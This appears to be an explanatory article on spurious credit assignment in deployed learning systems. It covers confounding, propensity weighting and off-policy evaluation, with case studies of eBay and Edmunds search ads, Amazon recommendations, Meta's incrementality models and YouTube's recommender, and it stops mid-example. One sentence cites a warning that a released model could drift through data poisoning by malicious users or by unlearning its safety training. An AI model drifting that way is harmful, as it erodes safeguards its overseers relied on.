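# Spurious credit assignment in systems that learn from their own deployment

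## How a system that learns from its results can credit the wrong action

Spurious credit assignment is the error of crediting an action with an outcome that the action did not cause. It is a particular risk for deployed systems that learn from their own results. For example, a program might choose which answer to send a customer and count a closed ticket as a success. A closed ticket is a field outcome, meaning something people observe after a deployed system has acted. A field outcome can be accurate and still mislead, because the customer might have solved the problem whatever the system did. If the system wrongly credits its answer, it sends that answer more often, and the mistake then affects the data it learns from next.

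For each person or task, the system can log what happened after the action it took, but never the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same situation had it acted differently. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) treats this as a problem of missing data, since a patient has one outcome with a treatment and another without it, and only one is ever observed. Anyone who wants to learn what an action does has to fill this gap by experiment or by assumption.

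### Why let a system learn after release

Most AI systems do not learn from their results in deployment. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) observes that they stay static while the world keeps changing. One obstacle for language models is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static.

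The simplest way for a system to learn on the job is frequent retraining. Engineers log what the system did and how it went, train a new version on the log and release it, and the new version produces the next log. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a careful form of this loop for robots, in which engineers record each episode as a success, failure, human takeover or recovery, look for gaps in ability, gather experience aimed at those gaps, update the model offline, and release it only after it passes tests on old and new tasks. Online learning shortens the cycle so that the system updates as results come in. A language-model agent can also learn with its parameters frozen, by keeping a written memory of past tasks and consulting it on later ones. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests such agents on feedback that arrives after a task is over. The weakest grade of this feedback corresponds to a customer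 confirming that the problem is solved.

There is a good case for letting a system learn from its own deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue against what they call "train-then-fix", the practice of training a policy and then freezing it. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an action in a situation. Conditions change after a policy is frozen, for several reasons. The system causes some changes itself, as when a recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters its users' tastes. Others come from outside, such as seasons and worn hardware. People also revise the goals they set, and situations arise that no finite training phase contained. Performance therefore declines until somebody notices and retrains the policy. Meanwhile, the system receives evaluations of its work but does not use them.

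Some systems that learn from their own deployment have shown real gains. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, repeated a cycle of release and data collection every one and a half to two hours, and ended up making 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its matching of drivers to riders learn from live results in 2021, and estimated the benefit at more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft had better evidence than a log of rides because, before the global rollout, it ran switchback experiments, which alternate between policies in live use and compare the results. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses Bosch maintenance data on 25 product configurations over five years. Methods designed to learn each new configuration without forgetting the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40%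 compared with the alternatives. Those alternatives included plain fine-tuning and other online methods, so the result is more informative about how to keep learning than about whether to do so.

Behdin and colleagues accept that companies already retrain their models regularly and that this counts as adaptation, but they say retraining usually waits for people to decide when to update and in what direction. They also answer the objection that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively beforehand, arguing that a frozen policy degrades too when the world changes. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* gives more weight to the risks of adaptation, warning that a model that was safe at release could drift because malicious users poison its data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

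They largely concede the most important objection here, which is that their argument covers only deployments with a trustworthy evaluative signal. They count click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback, but these measures can be reliable records of outcomes without being reliable evidence about the actions that came before them. A system can therefore record every click accurately and still learn the wrong thing from those records.

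### Credit and superstition

The credit-assignment problem is deciding how much of an outcome to attribute to each action that preceded it. Artificial intelligence researchers have written about it since at least 1961. A win at chess, for example, follows a long series of moves, and the result alone does not show which of them deserve the credit. With a deployed system, it is also possible that none of its actions contributed to the outcome.

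Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, described the same problem in organisations. They called it "superstitious learning", which happens when people feel strongly that they are learning but are wrong about the link between action and outcome. Their clearest example is a firm in very good times. Almost any routine succeeds, so the firm reinforces whichever routines it happens to be using and becomes committed to them because of more or less arbitrary early choices. In very bad times no routine works, so the firm keeps switching from one to another.

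*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* looked for the effect in a sample of US bank mergers. The higher managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse the next merger performed. This is suggestive, but it is a correlation, and banks whose managers gave high ratings may have differed from other banks in other ways. The mechanism is easier to see in a numerical example that can be checked completely.

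### A thousand support tickets

Suppose a company's support system handles 1,000 tickets, 500 easy and 500 hard. It answers each ticket with one of two standard replies, A or B. It sends A to 90% of the easy tickets and 10% of the hard ones, and B to the rest.

| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 405 of 450 resolved (90%) | 15 of 50 resolved (30%) | 420 of 500 resolved (84%) |
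| Reply B | 48 of 50 resolved (96%) | 225 of 450 resolved (50%) | 273 of 500 resolved (54.6%) |

B is the better reply for both easy and hard tickets, but A scores almost thirty points higher in the right-hand column because it was used mostly on easy tickets. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning something that influences both which action the system takes and the outcome.

At the rates in the table, if the system had sent A to everyone, it would have resolved 90% of the 500 easy tickets (450) and 30% of the 500 hard ones (150), or 60% overall. If it had sent B to everyone, it would have resolved 480 easy tickets and 250 hard ones, or 73%. Its actual mixture resolved 693 tickets, or 69.3%.

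If the system learns from the right-hand column, it switches every ticket to A, and overall success falls from 69.3% to 60%. The next update may not correct the error, because A's 60% in the new log is still higher than 54.6%, the last recorded figure for B. With no more B replies going out, B's figure will never be updated.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a real comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% to 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall success rate because doctors had mostly given it to the milder cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

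### Correcting the log with propensities

This error can be corrected using the probabilities with which the system chose its actions. The logging policy is the policy that was running when the data were collected. The propensity of a logged action is the probability that the logging policy would choose that action in that situation. Reply A has a propensity of 0.9 on an easy ticket and 0.1 on a hard one, and these values are reversed for reply B.

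Importance weighting counts each logged outcome in inverse proportion to its propensity. Write n for the number of all logged cases, y for the outcome of a case (1 if resolved, 0 if not) and p for the propensity of the action the system took in it. The estimated success rate of an action, had the system used it every time, is

(1/n) × the sum of y/p over the cases in which the system took that action.

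The sum runs over only some of the cases, but the division is by all of them. For the tickets:

- Reply A: (405/0.9 + 15/0.1) / 1,000 = (450 + 150) / 1,000 = 60%
- Reply B: (48/0.1 + 225/0.9) / 1,000 = (480 + 250) / 1,000 = 73%

Both figures come entirely from the log, and they match the counterfactual totals because each ticket also counts for similar tickets that received the other reply. For example, only one hard ticket in ten received reply A, so each one that did counts for itself and for nine others that received B. *Causal Inference* describes the result as a pseudo-population in which everybody appears once under each treatment, and traces the method to a 1952 proposal by Horvitz and Thompson for surveys that sample people with unequal probabilities.

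The same arithmetic works for a policy that nobody has tried yet. Estimating how well one policy (the target policy) would do from data collected under another (the logging policy) is called off-policy evaluation. Bottou and colleagues weight each outcome by the probability of the action under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. If the target policy sends B to every hard ticket and flips a fair coin for each easy one, the easy tickets contribute 405 × 0.5/0.9 + 48 × 0.5/0.1 = 465 resolutions and the hard ones 225 × 1/0.9 = 250, so this policy would have resolved 71.5% of the tickets.

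All of this depends on overlap, the condition that every action the target policy might take had some chance of being taken in the logged data. If the system had never sent A a hard ticket, no formula could estimate from the log how A does on hard tickets. When overlap is thin, an estimate is possible but unreliable. The estimate of 60% for A depends on just 15 hard tickets that A resolved, each counted ten times, so five more lucky resolutions would have raised it to 65%. Bottou and colleagues discard the cases with extreme weights and then bound how much the discarded cases could matter.

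### Deleting the record of difficulty

Suppose the company never stored whether a ticket was easy or hard. An analyst sees 1,000 tickets, of which 500 received A and 500 received B, and would naturally estimate the propensity as one half for both replies on every ticket. With that estimate, the formula gives (420/0.5) / 1,000 = 84% for A and (273/0.5) / 1,000 = 54.6% for B. The calculation produces no error, but these are the same misleading figures it was supposed to correct.

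Difficulty has become a hidden confounder, and nothing in the remaining data reveals it. As *Causal Inference* explains, the same table is compatible with a treatment that helps, harms or does nothing, depending on how the unrecorded risk factors were distributed between the groups. The analyst needs an assumption from outside the data to choose among these possibilities.

The correction still works without the difficulty column if the system saved the propensity, 0.9 or 0.1, when it made each choice, because the formula uses the propensity and not the difficulty itself. This helps when a machine chooses at random with known probabilities, but not when a human agent read the ticket and picked a reply by feel, since nobody can look up that person's propensities afterwards.

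*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes because of a road condition that no sensor logged. The same condition raises the chance of an accident, so a system that learns only from data on braking and accidents may attribute the accidents to the braking. The paper's remedies need further information, such as proxy measurements of the hidden factor, or an instrument, a variable that changes the action and affects the outcome only through the action. These remedies rest on assumptions about how the extra variables relate to the hidden factor.

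Recording more factors helps, but it is hard to know how many are enough. In logs from the Bing search engine, Bottou and colleagues found that splitting the pages by one recorded score reversed the apparent effect of the top advertisement on clicks on the advertisement below it. They then pointed out that an unknown confounder might reverse it again, and concluded that "making sense out of such data is just too complex!"

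### Five sources of spurious credit

Unequal difficulty is only one way for credit to go astray. The support system could go wrong in any of these:

- Confounding by what the system encounters: a reply looks good because it went mostly to tickets that were easy to resolve.
- Outcomes that would have happened anyway: the customer had already found the answer when the reply arrived, much as a shopper on the way to eBay may click an eBay ad.
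- Outcomes recorded only for some actions: tickets that the system passes to a human leave its log, so it never learns how they ended.
- Chance: two equally good replies, each resolving 60% of tickets, will differ by three or more resolutions in roughly four comparisons out of ten if each goes to only 20 tickets.
- The system's own effect on later data: once it sends only A, its next log contains only A, and customers whom A served badly may have stopped writing in.

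The last of these is a feedback loop, in which a system's actions shape the data it learns from next. The loop can make an error from any other source permanent, as happened with the stale figure for B.

### What random assignment repairs, and what more data does not

If the company assigns replies by flipping a fair coin, each reply gets about 250 easy and 250 hard tickets. A resolves 225 easy and 75 hard tickets, or 60% of its 500, and B resolves 240 easy and 125 hard tickets, or 73%. The company can compare these rates directly, without weighting them or knowing that difficulty matters. The coin flip doesn't depend on difficulty, the customer's mood or anything else about the ticket, so these can skew the comparison only by chance. Bottou and colleagues stress that this holds for both known and unknown confounders. *Causal Inference* explains that if the assistants running an experiment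 had mixed up the two groups and treated the wrong one, the expected result would have been the same.

To measure how many outcomes would have happened anyway, the company has to keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group of customers that the system does not touch. If 55% of tickets in the holdout resolve on their own, then reply A accounts for only five of its 60 percentage points, and reply B for 18 of its 73. A trial of A against B would have ranked the two replies correctly but would not have shown how little A contributed.

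More data of the same kind achieves none of this, because a larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance but not the bias. A log of a million tickets from the original policy would still put A at 84% and B at 54.6%, just with more precision. *Causal Inference* illustrates this with a family of twenty Greek gods, some of whom receive heart transplants. Seven of the thirteen with transplants die, against three of the seven without, yet ten of the twenty would have died if all had been treated and ten if none had. The book then supposes that each god stands for a billion identical people. The gap between the groups stays the same, because it exists only because sicker gods got the transplants.

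For logs with known propensities, Bottou and colleagues compute two margins of error that show which kind of data shortage a log has. If the first is wide, the sample is too small, and the engineers should keep collecting data as before. If the second is wide, the logging policy rarely tried the actions in question, and only changing how the system chooses actions will help. Neither margin would reveal a hidden confounder in a log where people chose the actions for reasons they did not record.

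Experiments can be unethical or too slow. Bottou and colleagues say a typical test of an advertising system takes a couple of months. Treating one customer can also affect another. For example, a Lyft driver sent to one rider is no longer available to the next. An advertising auction involves several advertisers at once, so randomising users and advertisers together is probably impossible. Randomisation also doesn't help with outcomes that no one records.

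A deployed system can still run a small, permanent experiment by exploring, which means taking some actions at random to learn what they do. If the support system had kept sending B to a random tenth of its tickets after its mistaken switch to A, about 100 of the next thousand tickets would have received B. About 73 of those would have been resolved, compared with 60% of the tickets that received A, and the error would have shown up within one update. Exploration usually has a drawback, because some customers get the reply that looks worse at the time, and a system that selects its actions by recent success will tend to cut it. Levitt and March saw the same tendency in firms, where ordinary learning settles into stable routines and extinguishes the experimentation it depends on.

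## Search ads at eBay and recommendations at Amazon that took credit for existing demand

Outcomes that would have happened anyway are easiest to measure in advertising, because a company can switch its ads off in some places, leave them running in others and compare sales. eBay did this in 2012 with its search ads, the paid links that appear above or beside a search engine's ordinary results. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), who all worked for eBay's research group during the study, report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* that the company was buying ads on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, such as "cell phone" and "used gibson les paul". Algorithms that were updated daily managed them all and fed automatically into the ad systems of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

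A search engine charges the advertiser only when somebody clicks, and the advertiser can then see what that visitor buys. Advertisers usually credit the sale to the ad. eBay, for example, credited its ads with everything a user bought within 24 hours of clicking a paid link on Google. In 2013, Google advised advertisers to calculate their return by subtracting the cost of the ads from the revenue from sales made through them, then dividing by that cost.

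Shoppers choose whether to click an ad. Those who already intend to buy on eBay are more likely both to click an eBay ad and to buy something, so their intention is a confounder. It also raises eBay's ad spending, because eBay pays for every click. Importance weighting could not have corrected for this intention, because eBay had not been withholding its ads from anyone at random.

### Switching the ads off

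In March 2012 eBay stopped advertising on searches that contained its own name, such as "ebay shoes", on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept those ads on Google. Clicks to eBay from Microsoft's engine were 5.6% lower afterwards, but most of that fall was seasonal. Blake and colleagues used the traffic from Google to adjust for the season and estimated that removing the ads lost eBay only about 0.5% of clicks. Nearly everyone who would have clicked the ad clicked the free link instead.

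The test's well-known figure of 99.5% is the share of all clicks, paid and unpaid, that eBay kept. The loss was about 1.5% of the paid clicks alone. The estimate is also rough, and the true loss could be a few per cent. Two later tests had similar results. When eBay stopped the ads on Google in July 2012, traffic fell by 3%, but there was no comparison group to correct for the season. In Germany in January 2013, eBay stopped the ads in a random half of the 16 states and found no measurable effect on revenue, although 16 regions are too few for a precise estimate.

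People who search for "eBay" are an extreme case, since they have already chosen where to go. Someone who searches for a used guitar may not have eBay in mind. For these other searches, eBay ran a larger test using a Google feature that let advertisers bid differently by region. It randomly picked 133 of the 210 US media markets and divided them into two groups whose past sales had risen and fallen together. It then turned off the ads in one group, chosen by coin flip, for 60 days. That group's 68 markets held about 30% of eBay's US traffic.

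Attributed sales in those markets fell by more than 72%, but total sales barely moved. The analysis used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in sales where the ads kept running from the change where they stopped. The estimated contribution of the ads was 0.66% of sales, with a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be zero.

The ads did produce extra clicks. Without them, total clicks to eBay fell by about 58% of the number of lost ad clicks, so unpaid links replaced less than half of those clicks. Studies that Google released had found that 89% were not replaced. But one shopper can click from Google to eBay several times in a sitting, and the extra clicks did not lead to extra sales. A system that learned from clicks would therefore still have overvalued the ads, even with a perfectly randomised experiment.

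### Returns of 4,100% and of −63%

In eBay's data from before the test, 10% more spending on search ads went with about 9% more revenue across regions and days. Blake and colleagues converted this and their other estimates into a return on investment, meaning the revenue the ads brought in minus their cost, as a percentage of the cost.

| How the return was estimated | Return on investment |
|---|---|
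| Revenue compared with spending | over 4,100% |
| The same, allowing for region and date | over 1,400% |
| Regional experiment | −63% (95% interval: −124% to −3%) |

The calculation of the experimental return uses public figures of about $2,881 million for US revenue and $51 million for search advertising, because eBay keeps its regional accounts confidential. If the ads added 0.66% to revenue, they brought in about $19 million, or 37 cents for each dollar spent. To break even, they would have had to add about 1.8%. The confidence interval for the return extends below −100% because the data are also consistent with the ads slightly reducing sales.

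The gap between the two kinds of estimate comes mostly from eBay's regular customers. Ads increased new user registrations and purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year, and they had a clear effect on people who had not bought anything for more than a year. Among people who bought more than about three times a year, the effect was close to zero. But these frequent buyers accounted for most of the attributed sales and most of the spending, because they buy so often and sometimes reach eBay through an ad. Even users who bought more than 50 times a year went through a paid link for 4% of their purchases.

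Attributed sales were therefore concentrated among the customers on whom the ads had the least effect. Unlike an overestimate that applied equally to everyone, this one could reverse a learning system's ranking of customers. A bidding algorithm that followed the reversed ranking would spend more on reaching people who were coming anyway.

Blake and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across 378 product categories and found none, so the ads' effect depended on how well the shopper already knew eBay. They measured only short-term returns, which may understate the value of ads that bring in new customers, since those customers may go on buying for years. This limitation matters less for frequent buyers, who already knew the site and kept coming back without the ads.

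### Instrumental variables

The experiment also offered a way to repair the original comparison of spending with revenue. Spending varies for many reasons, and shoppers' intentions are one of them, but some of the variation came only from the decision to switch off the ads in certain regions. That decision can serve as an instrumental variable, or instrument, because it affects revenue only through the ads. An instrument must also have no common cause with the outcome, which the coin flip ensured. For an instrument that is either on or off, the basic estimate is a ratio:

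(difference in the outcome between on and off) / (difference in the action between on and off).

At eBay, the action is spending on ads and the outcome is revenue. Using the experiment as an instrument, Blake and colleagues found that each dollar spent raised revenue by about 20 cents, a return of −80%. When they worked in percentages, they found that 10% more spending raised revenue by about 0.02%. The ordinary comparison had given 1.3% for the same increase in spending, even after controlling for region and date.

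The researchers used a second instrument to check the experiment. eBay had rejected several possible divisions of the 133 markets because the groups' past sales did not match well, so the final test group was not purely random. The 133 markets had themselves been chosen purely at random, however, and using membership in that set as the instrument gave an estimate that the ads added about 0.2% to sales. The margin of error was about twice as wide as in the main analysis, as often happens when an estimate uses only part of the variation in the data.

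### Amazon's recommendations and sudden crowds

Researchers outside a company cannot switch off its ads or recommendations, but they can sometimes find an event that serves as an instrument. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) did this for Amazon's product recommendations in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*. They used the browsing histories of people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their data. The histories covered 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products between September 2013 and May 2014. Amazon's web addresses include a code for the kind of link a visitor followed, so the researchers could tell which visits came through recommendations.

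About 30% of product-page views on Amazon came from clicks on recommendations. But a shopper who clicks on a recommended winter hat while looking at gloves in November may well have wanted a hat already, and might have searched for one a minute later. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" list makes such overlaps common because it selects products that the same people tend to want.

A burst of publicity doesn't separate the two explanations by itself. When the writer George Saunders appeared on *The Colbert Report* in January 2013 to promote a new book, many people visited its page on Amazon, and some clicked through to his earlier books. The appearance could also have made people curious about the earlier books directly. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which interest in one product jumped while interest in the products recommended beside it stayed flat. They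 proceeded as follows:

1. Find a sudden rise in visits to a product. The day's visits had to be at least five times the product's median, five times the previous day's figure and five times the average of the week before, and at least ten different people had to visit. This produced 4,774 events.
2. Check that direct demand for the recommended products was steady. Direct visits are those that come from searching or browsing. Over the week before the event and the day itself, they could vary by no more than 30% of the jump in visits to the first product. About 90% of the events passed.
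3. Divide the rise in recommendation clicks by the rise in visits. The result is the causal click rate, the share of the extra visitors who reached another product because Amazon recommended it.
4. Apply that rate to the product's visitors in the week before the event, and compare the result with the recommendation clicks that they actually made.

Suppose a book usually gets 50 visits a day and 6 clicks on its recommendations. One day it gets 350 visits and 15 clicks. The extra 300 visits came with 9 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is 3%. At that rate the usual 50 visits would produce 1.5 clicks, a quarter of the 6 in the log.

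These proportions match the real results. The causal click rate was about 3%, and the recommendations caused at most about 25% of the clicks on them. Sharma and colleagues call the rest convenience clicks, because people would have found the item anyway and the recommendation only saved them some effort. Unlike eBay with its search ads, Amazon doesn't pay a search engine for these clicks, but a recommender that trains on its own click logs will count every one as a success.

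The calculation is the same ratio as before, with the sudden rise as the instrument, seeing the product's page as the action, and the recommendation click as the outcome. It assumes that steady direct visits mean steady underlying interest in the recommended product, and that the event changed the number of clicks only by bringing more people to the page. A sale would violate the second assumption, because a discount makes the neighbouring products look expensive, which discourages clicks. The researchers checked price histories for 30 of the products and saw no noticeable change on the day. Leaving out visits from deal websites or the Christmas season made little difference.

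The causal click rate depends somewhat on the 30% limit in the second step. A much looser limit raises the rate to about 4%, but many of the events then involve interest in both products rising together. A much stricter limit leaves mainly products with so little traffic that nobody clicks on anything.

This kind of instrument also measures the effect only for the people it influences, here the visitors who arrive in a sudden crowd. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. The products studied were more popular than average and included a disproportionate number of ebooks. On the day of the crowd, their visitors were also somewhat more likely than usual to be people who mostly browsed that kind of product. The study covers one type of recommendation, which Amazon did not personalize, and it counts page views because purchases could not be identified reliably from the logs.

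Sharma and colleagues regard 25% as an upper bound because their fourth step assumes that none of the usual visitors would have found the recommended product otherwise. Shoppers would probably search harder if Amazon removed all its recommendations at once. But the bound holds only if the usual visitors respond to recommendations no more than the crowd does. People who come for one book in the news might look around less than Amazon's regular shoppers, so the true share could be higher than 25%.

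If 25% of recommendation clicks are causal and recommendations bring 30% of traffic, they cause about 8% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a 2012 trial on a Latin American shopping site, which randomly showed or hid recommendations for 600,000 users. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. This gives the 25% figure some outside support, but the sites and measures differ, so the trial does not directly test the Amazon result.

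### A smaller brand

eBay is one of the best-known shopping sites in the world, and advertising its name to people who have just typed it is an easy case for finding waste. Coviello, Gneezy and Goette (2017), in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, ran a similar test at Edmunds.com, an American site with information about cars. The company had about 700 employees and more than $200 million in annual revenue, and it faced rivals of similar size. As the three economists explain in VoxEU's *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*, they stopped the ads on searches for the company's name in a random 105 of the 210 US media markets in the autumn of 2015.

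More than half of the paid traffic disappeared, and about 72% disappeared in markets that had relied heavily on these ads. The economists think the missing visitors probably went to competitors that had bid on the word "Edmunds", although they say they do not know why the result differs so much from eBay's. *The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors* describes another experiment, in which people who searched for a company's name mostly seemed to be trying to reach that company's site, and a rival stood to gain very little from a better ad position. Competing ads on a company's name therefore don't always divert its visitors.

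The Edmunds result shows that eBay's 99.5% figure cannot be assumed to hold at other firms. The experiment measured only visits, so it does not show that the ads at Edmunds paid for themselves. eBay's ads on general searches also brought in extra clicks, but those clicks added almost nothing to sales.

### How large an advertising experiment has to be

If the answer varies from firm to firm, every advertiser would seem to need its own experiment. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) shows why this is hard. It analyses 25 randomised experiments with large US retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on display ads. Most customers buy nothing in a given fortnight and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation of sales per person was typically about ten times the average.

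Their typical retail campaign costs 14 cents per person. With a profit margin of 50%, it must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales are $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. If N people see the ads and another N do not, the size of the effect relative to its standard error is

t = √(N/2) × (0.35 / 75).

With a million people in each group, t is about 3.3, and the experiment would detect the ads' effect about 95% of the time. With 100,000 in each group, t is about 1.04, and it would miss the effect 74% of the time, even though the campaign was a good investment.

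An ad can increase sales and still lose money, so an experiment that detects an effect may not show whether the ad was profitable. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to do so. The median confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide. Lewis and Rao caution that these results may not apply to small firms or new products, for which a profitable campaign has to raise sales by a larger percentage.

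The eBay experiment was much larger than these but had the same problem. In the version that Lewis and Rao discuss, the estimated return was −68% and the confidence interval reached +16%, so the ads might have been profitable. In the 2014 version, the upper end of the interval was −3%. The evidence that the ads lost money is therefore statistically borderline, but both versions clearly rule out a return of 1,400%.

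Advertisers also can't avoid the problem by going back to ordinary logs, which have far more data but a worse bias. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 in profit from each sale it causes. It breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see the ad were already one percentage point more likely to buy than those who don't see it, that difference would be 60 times the effect of a break-even ad.

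Adding a holdout to each campaign therefore does not give a system that learns from its results a usable signal for each one. The credit would be unbiased but mostly noise. Lewis and Rao suggest that some firms could learn their average return by running repeated experiments at $500,000 each, but the result of any single campaign would hardly change a sensible prior estimate.

### Training on incremental sales

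An advertising platform can pool far more experiments than any one advertiser. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised April 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer use this advantage to predict incremental conversions, which are purchases or other desired actions that would not have happened without the ad. Moakler works at Meta, which supplied the data. Gordon and Zettelmeyer have held part-time positions there and now have appointments at Amazon.

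PIE treats each past experiment as one training example. The inputs include the campaign's budget and targeting, the share of the intended audience that saw the ads, and the number of last-click conversions, which are purchases made within a set period after a click on the ad. The target is the number of incremental conversions per dollar, measured with the experiment's control group. After training on many experiments, the model can estimate the effect of a campaign that had no control group.

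Gordon and colleagues used 2,226 experimental results from large campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. PIE explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar among campaigns it had not trained on, while last-click conversions taken at face value explained 19%. The researchers also used each method to judge whether a campaign had passed a given threshold of success. PIE's result differed from the experiment's in 8–12% of cases, compared with 12–20% for last-click.

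Last-click conversions were nevertheless the most useful input. They overstated the true effect by a third on average, but campaigns with more of them usually had larger effects, so the model could learn how much to discount them. The raw count was only about 1.2 times the true figure for online shops, but twice as high as the true figure for travel companies. Gordon and colleagues warn against expecting last-click conversions to be as useful for search ads. Someone who clicks on an ad while scrolling through Facebook probably wasn't looking for the product, whereas someone who searches for it was, so a click on a search ad is weaker evidence of the ad's effect.

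PIE's accuracy also fell from 87% to 72% for advertisers that were not in its training data. When the researchers trained it only on medium and large advertisers and tested it on small ones, its accuracy was 30%, although they had just 55 results from small advertisers. With only 50 experiments to train on, its accuracy was 37%, so few companies could build such a model from their own experiments.

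PIE measures a campaign after it has ended, but a platform must also decide whom to show an ad. Platforms usually train their delivery systems to find people who will convert. Such a system can succeed by finding people who were already about to buy, which is the problem eBay had. In an internal Facebook study that later became a trial exhibit, employees worried that automated placement "just finds likely converters without generating incremental value to advertisers", and they used experiments with a holdout to find out whether it did.

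Meta now lets advertisers choose incremental conversions as the target. It announced the option in autumn 2024 and released it in spring 2025 (Loomer, 2025, *Incremental Attribution Explained*). Machine-learning models predict which conversions the ads caused, and PPC Land reports that the system optimises for these in real time. The advertiser does not have to withhold ads from anybody because, as AdExchanger explains, Meta has already trained the system on data from thousands of earlier campaigns. Gordon and colleagues describe Meta's system as similar to PIE, though Meta developed it independently. Amazon uses a version of PIE to calibrate the models that divide credit among the ads a customer has seen.

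There is little public evidence that Meta's incremental attribution setting improves results. Loomer's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting* repeats Meta's claim that advertisers in its tests gained over 20% more incremental conversions on average, but gives no details of the tests. PPC Land reports that the feature reached an annual run-rate of several billion dollars within seven months, which shows only that advertisers adopted it. Platforms also have an interest in how advertisers divide the credit. A white paper on the website of IAB UK, a trade body for digital advertising, argues that last-click attribution gives search too much credit, and says that other methods assign 31% of Meta's incremental conversions to other channels. Blake and colleagues had noted that advertising firms, publishers and analytics consultants all benefit when advertisers spend more.

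A model that predicts incremental sales can go out of date. When Gordon and colleagues trained PIE on campaigns from 2019 and used it on campaigns from 2020, accuracy fell from 81% to 60%, even though all the campaigns came from a period of about four months that included Christmas. Training ad delivery on the predictions could make the model go out of date faster, because it changes who sees the ads and therefore the relationship between clicks and real effects that the model learned. Detecting such a change would require new experiments with a holdout. John Chen, a senior director at Google, recommends using incrementality studies to calibrate other models, but most advertisers run only one or two a year, according to Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*.

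## YouTube's recommender, trained on clicks that the system itself selected

A holdout measures how much a recommendation adds to what people would have done anyway, but it does not show which of several million videos to recommend. The recommender learns that from its logs, which contain reactions only to videos that earlier versions selected. Videos that those versions showed often will have more clicks than videos they rarely showed, even if people would have liked the rarely shown ones more.

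Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) named this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. It occurs when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it. Users' tastes are the confounder because they affect both what the system recommends, through past clicks, and what users click on now.

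The three researchers simulated communities of 100 users, so they knew how much each user would enjoy each item. At every step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item, favouring those near the top of the list. One recommender ranked items by popularity, another by their attributes, a third by the choices of a user's friends and a fourth by patterns in everyone's past behaviour. As benchmarks, a fifth ranked items at random and a sixth ranked them by users' true preferences. Each recommender either trained once, halfway through, or retrained at every step after the first ten.

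Chaney and colleagues then compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap kept growing under every recommender except the random one, and users gained nothing from the extra similarity. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. The simulation assumes fixed tastes and a simple rule for choosing, so it shows that retraining can have this effect but not how large the effect is on a real platform.

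The same confounding distorts tests on old data, which favour recommenders similar to the one that collected the data. For example, researchers often compare methods using public ratings from MovieLens, a film site that recommends by collaborative filtering, which relies on the behaviour of similar users. Collaborative filtering will probably do well on those ratings. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could make users better off and their choices less alike, even with repeated training.

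### What an uncorrected recommender learns

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google applied such weights at YouTube. The paper's model was one of many candidate generators, which pick a shortlist from millions of videos. A separate ranking model then scored the shortlisted videos before any appeared on the homepage or beside another video.

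YouTube trained the generator with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes each logged action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The reward reflected activities such as clicking and watching, added up over the next four to ten hours. A recommended video that nobody clicked received no reward.

REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained chose the logged actions. At YouTube, new data arrived only every few hours, and the policy changed many times in between. Other recommenders, with very different policies, had chosen many of the logged videos.

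Chen and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with ten items, where item 1 gives a reward of 1, item 2 gives 2, and so on up to 10. The logging policy favours the worst items, choosing item 1 ten times in 55 and item 10 once in 55. Without a correction, the learned probability of each item is proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the logging policy chose it. Items 5 and 6 each get 13.6%, while item 10 gets 4.5%, the same as item 1. The average reward rises from 4 under the logging policy to 5.5, but always choosing item 10 would give 10.

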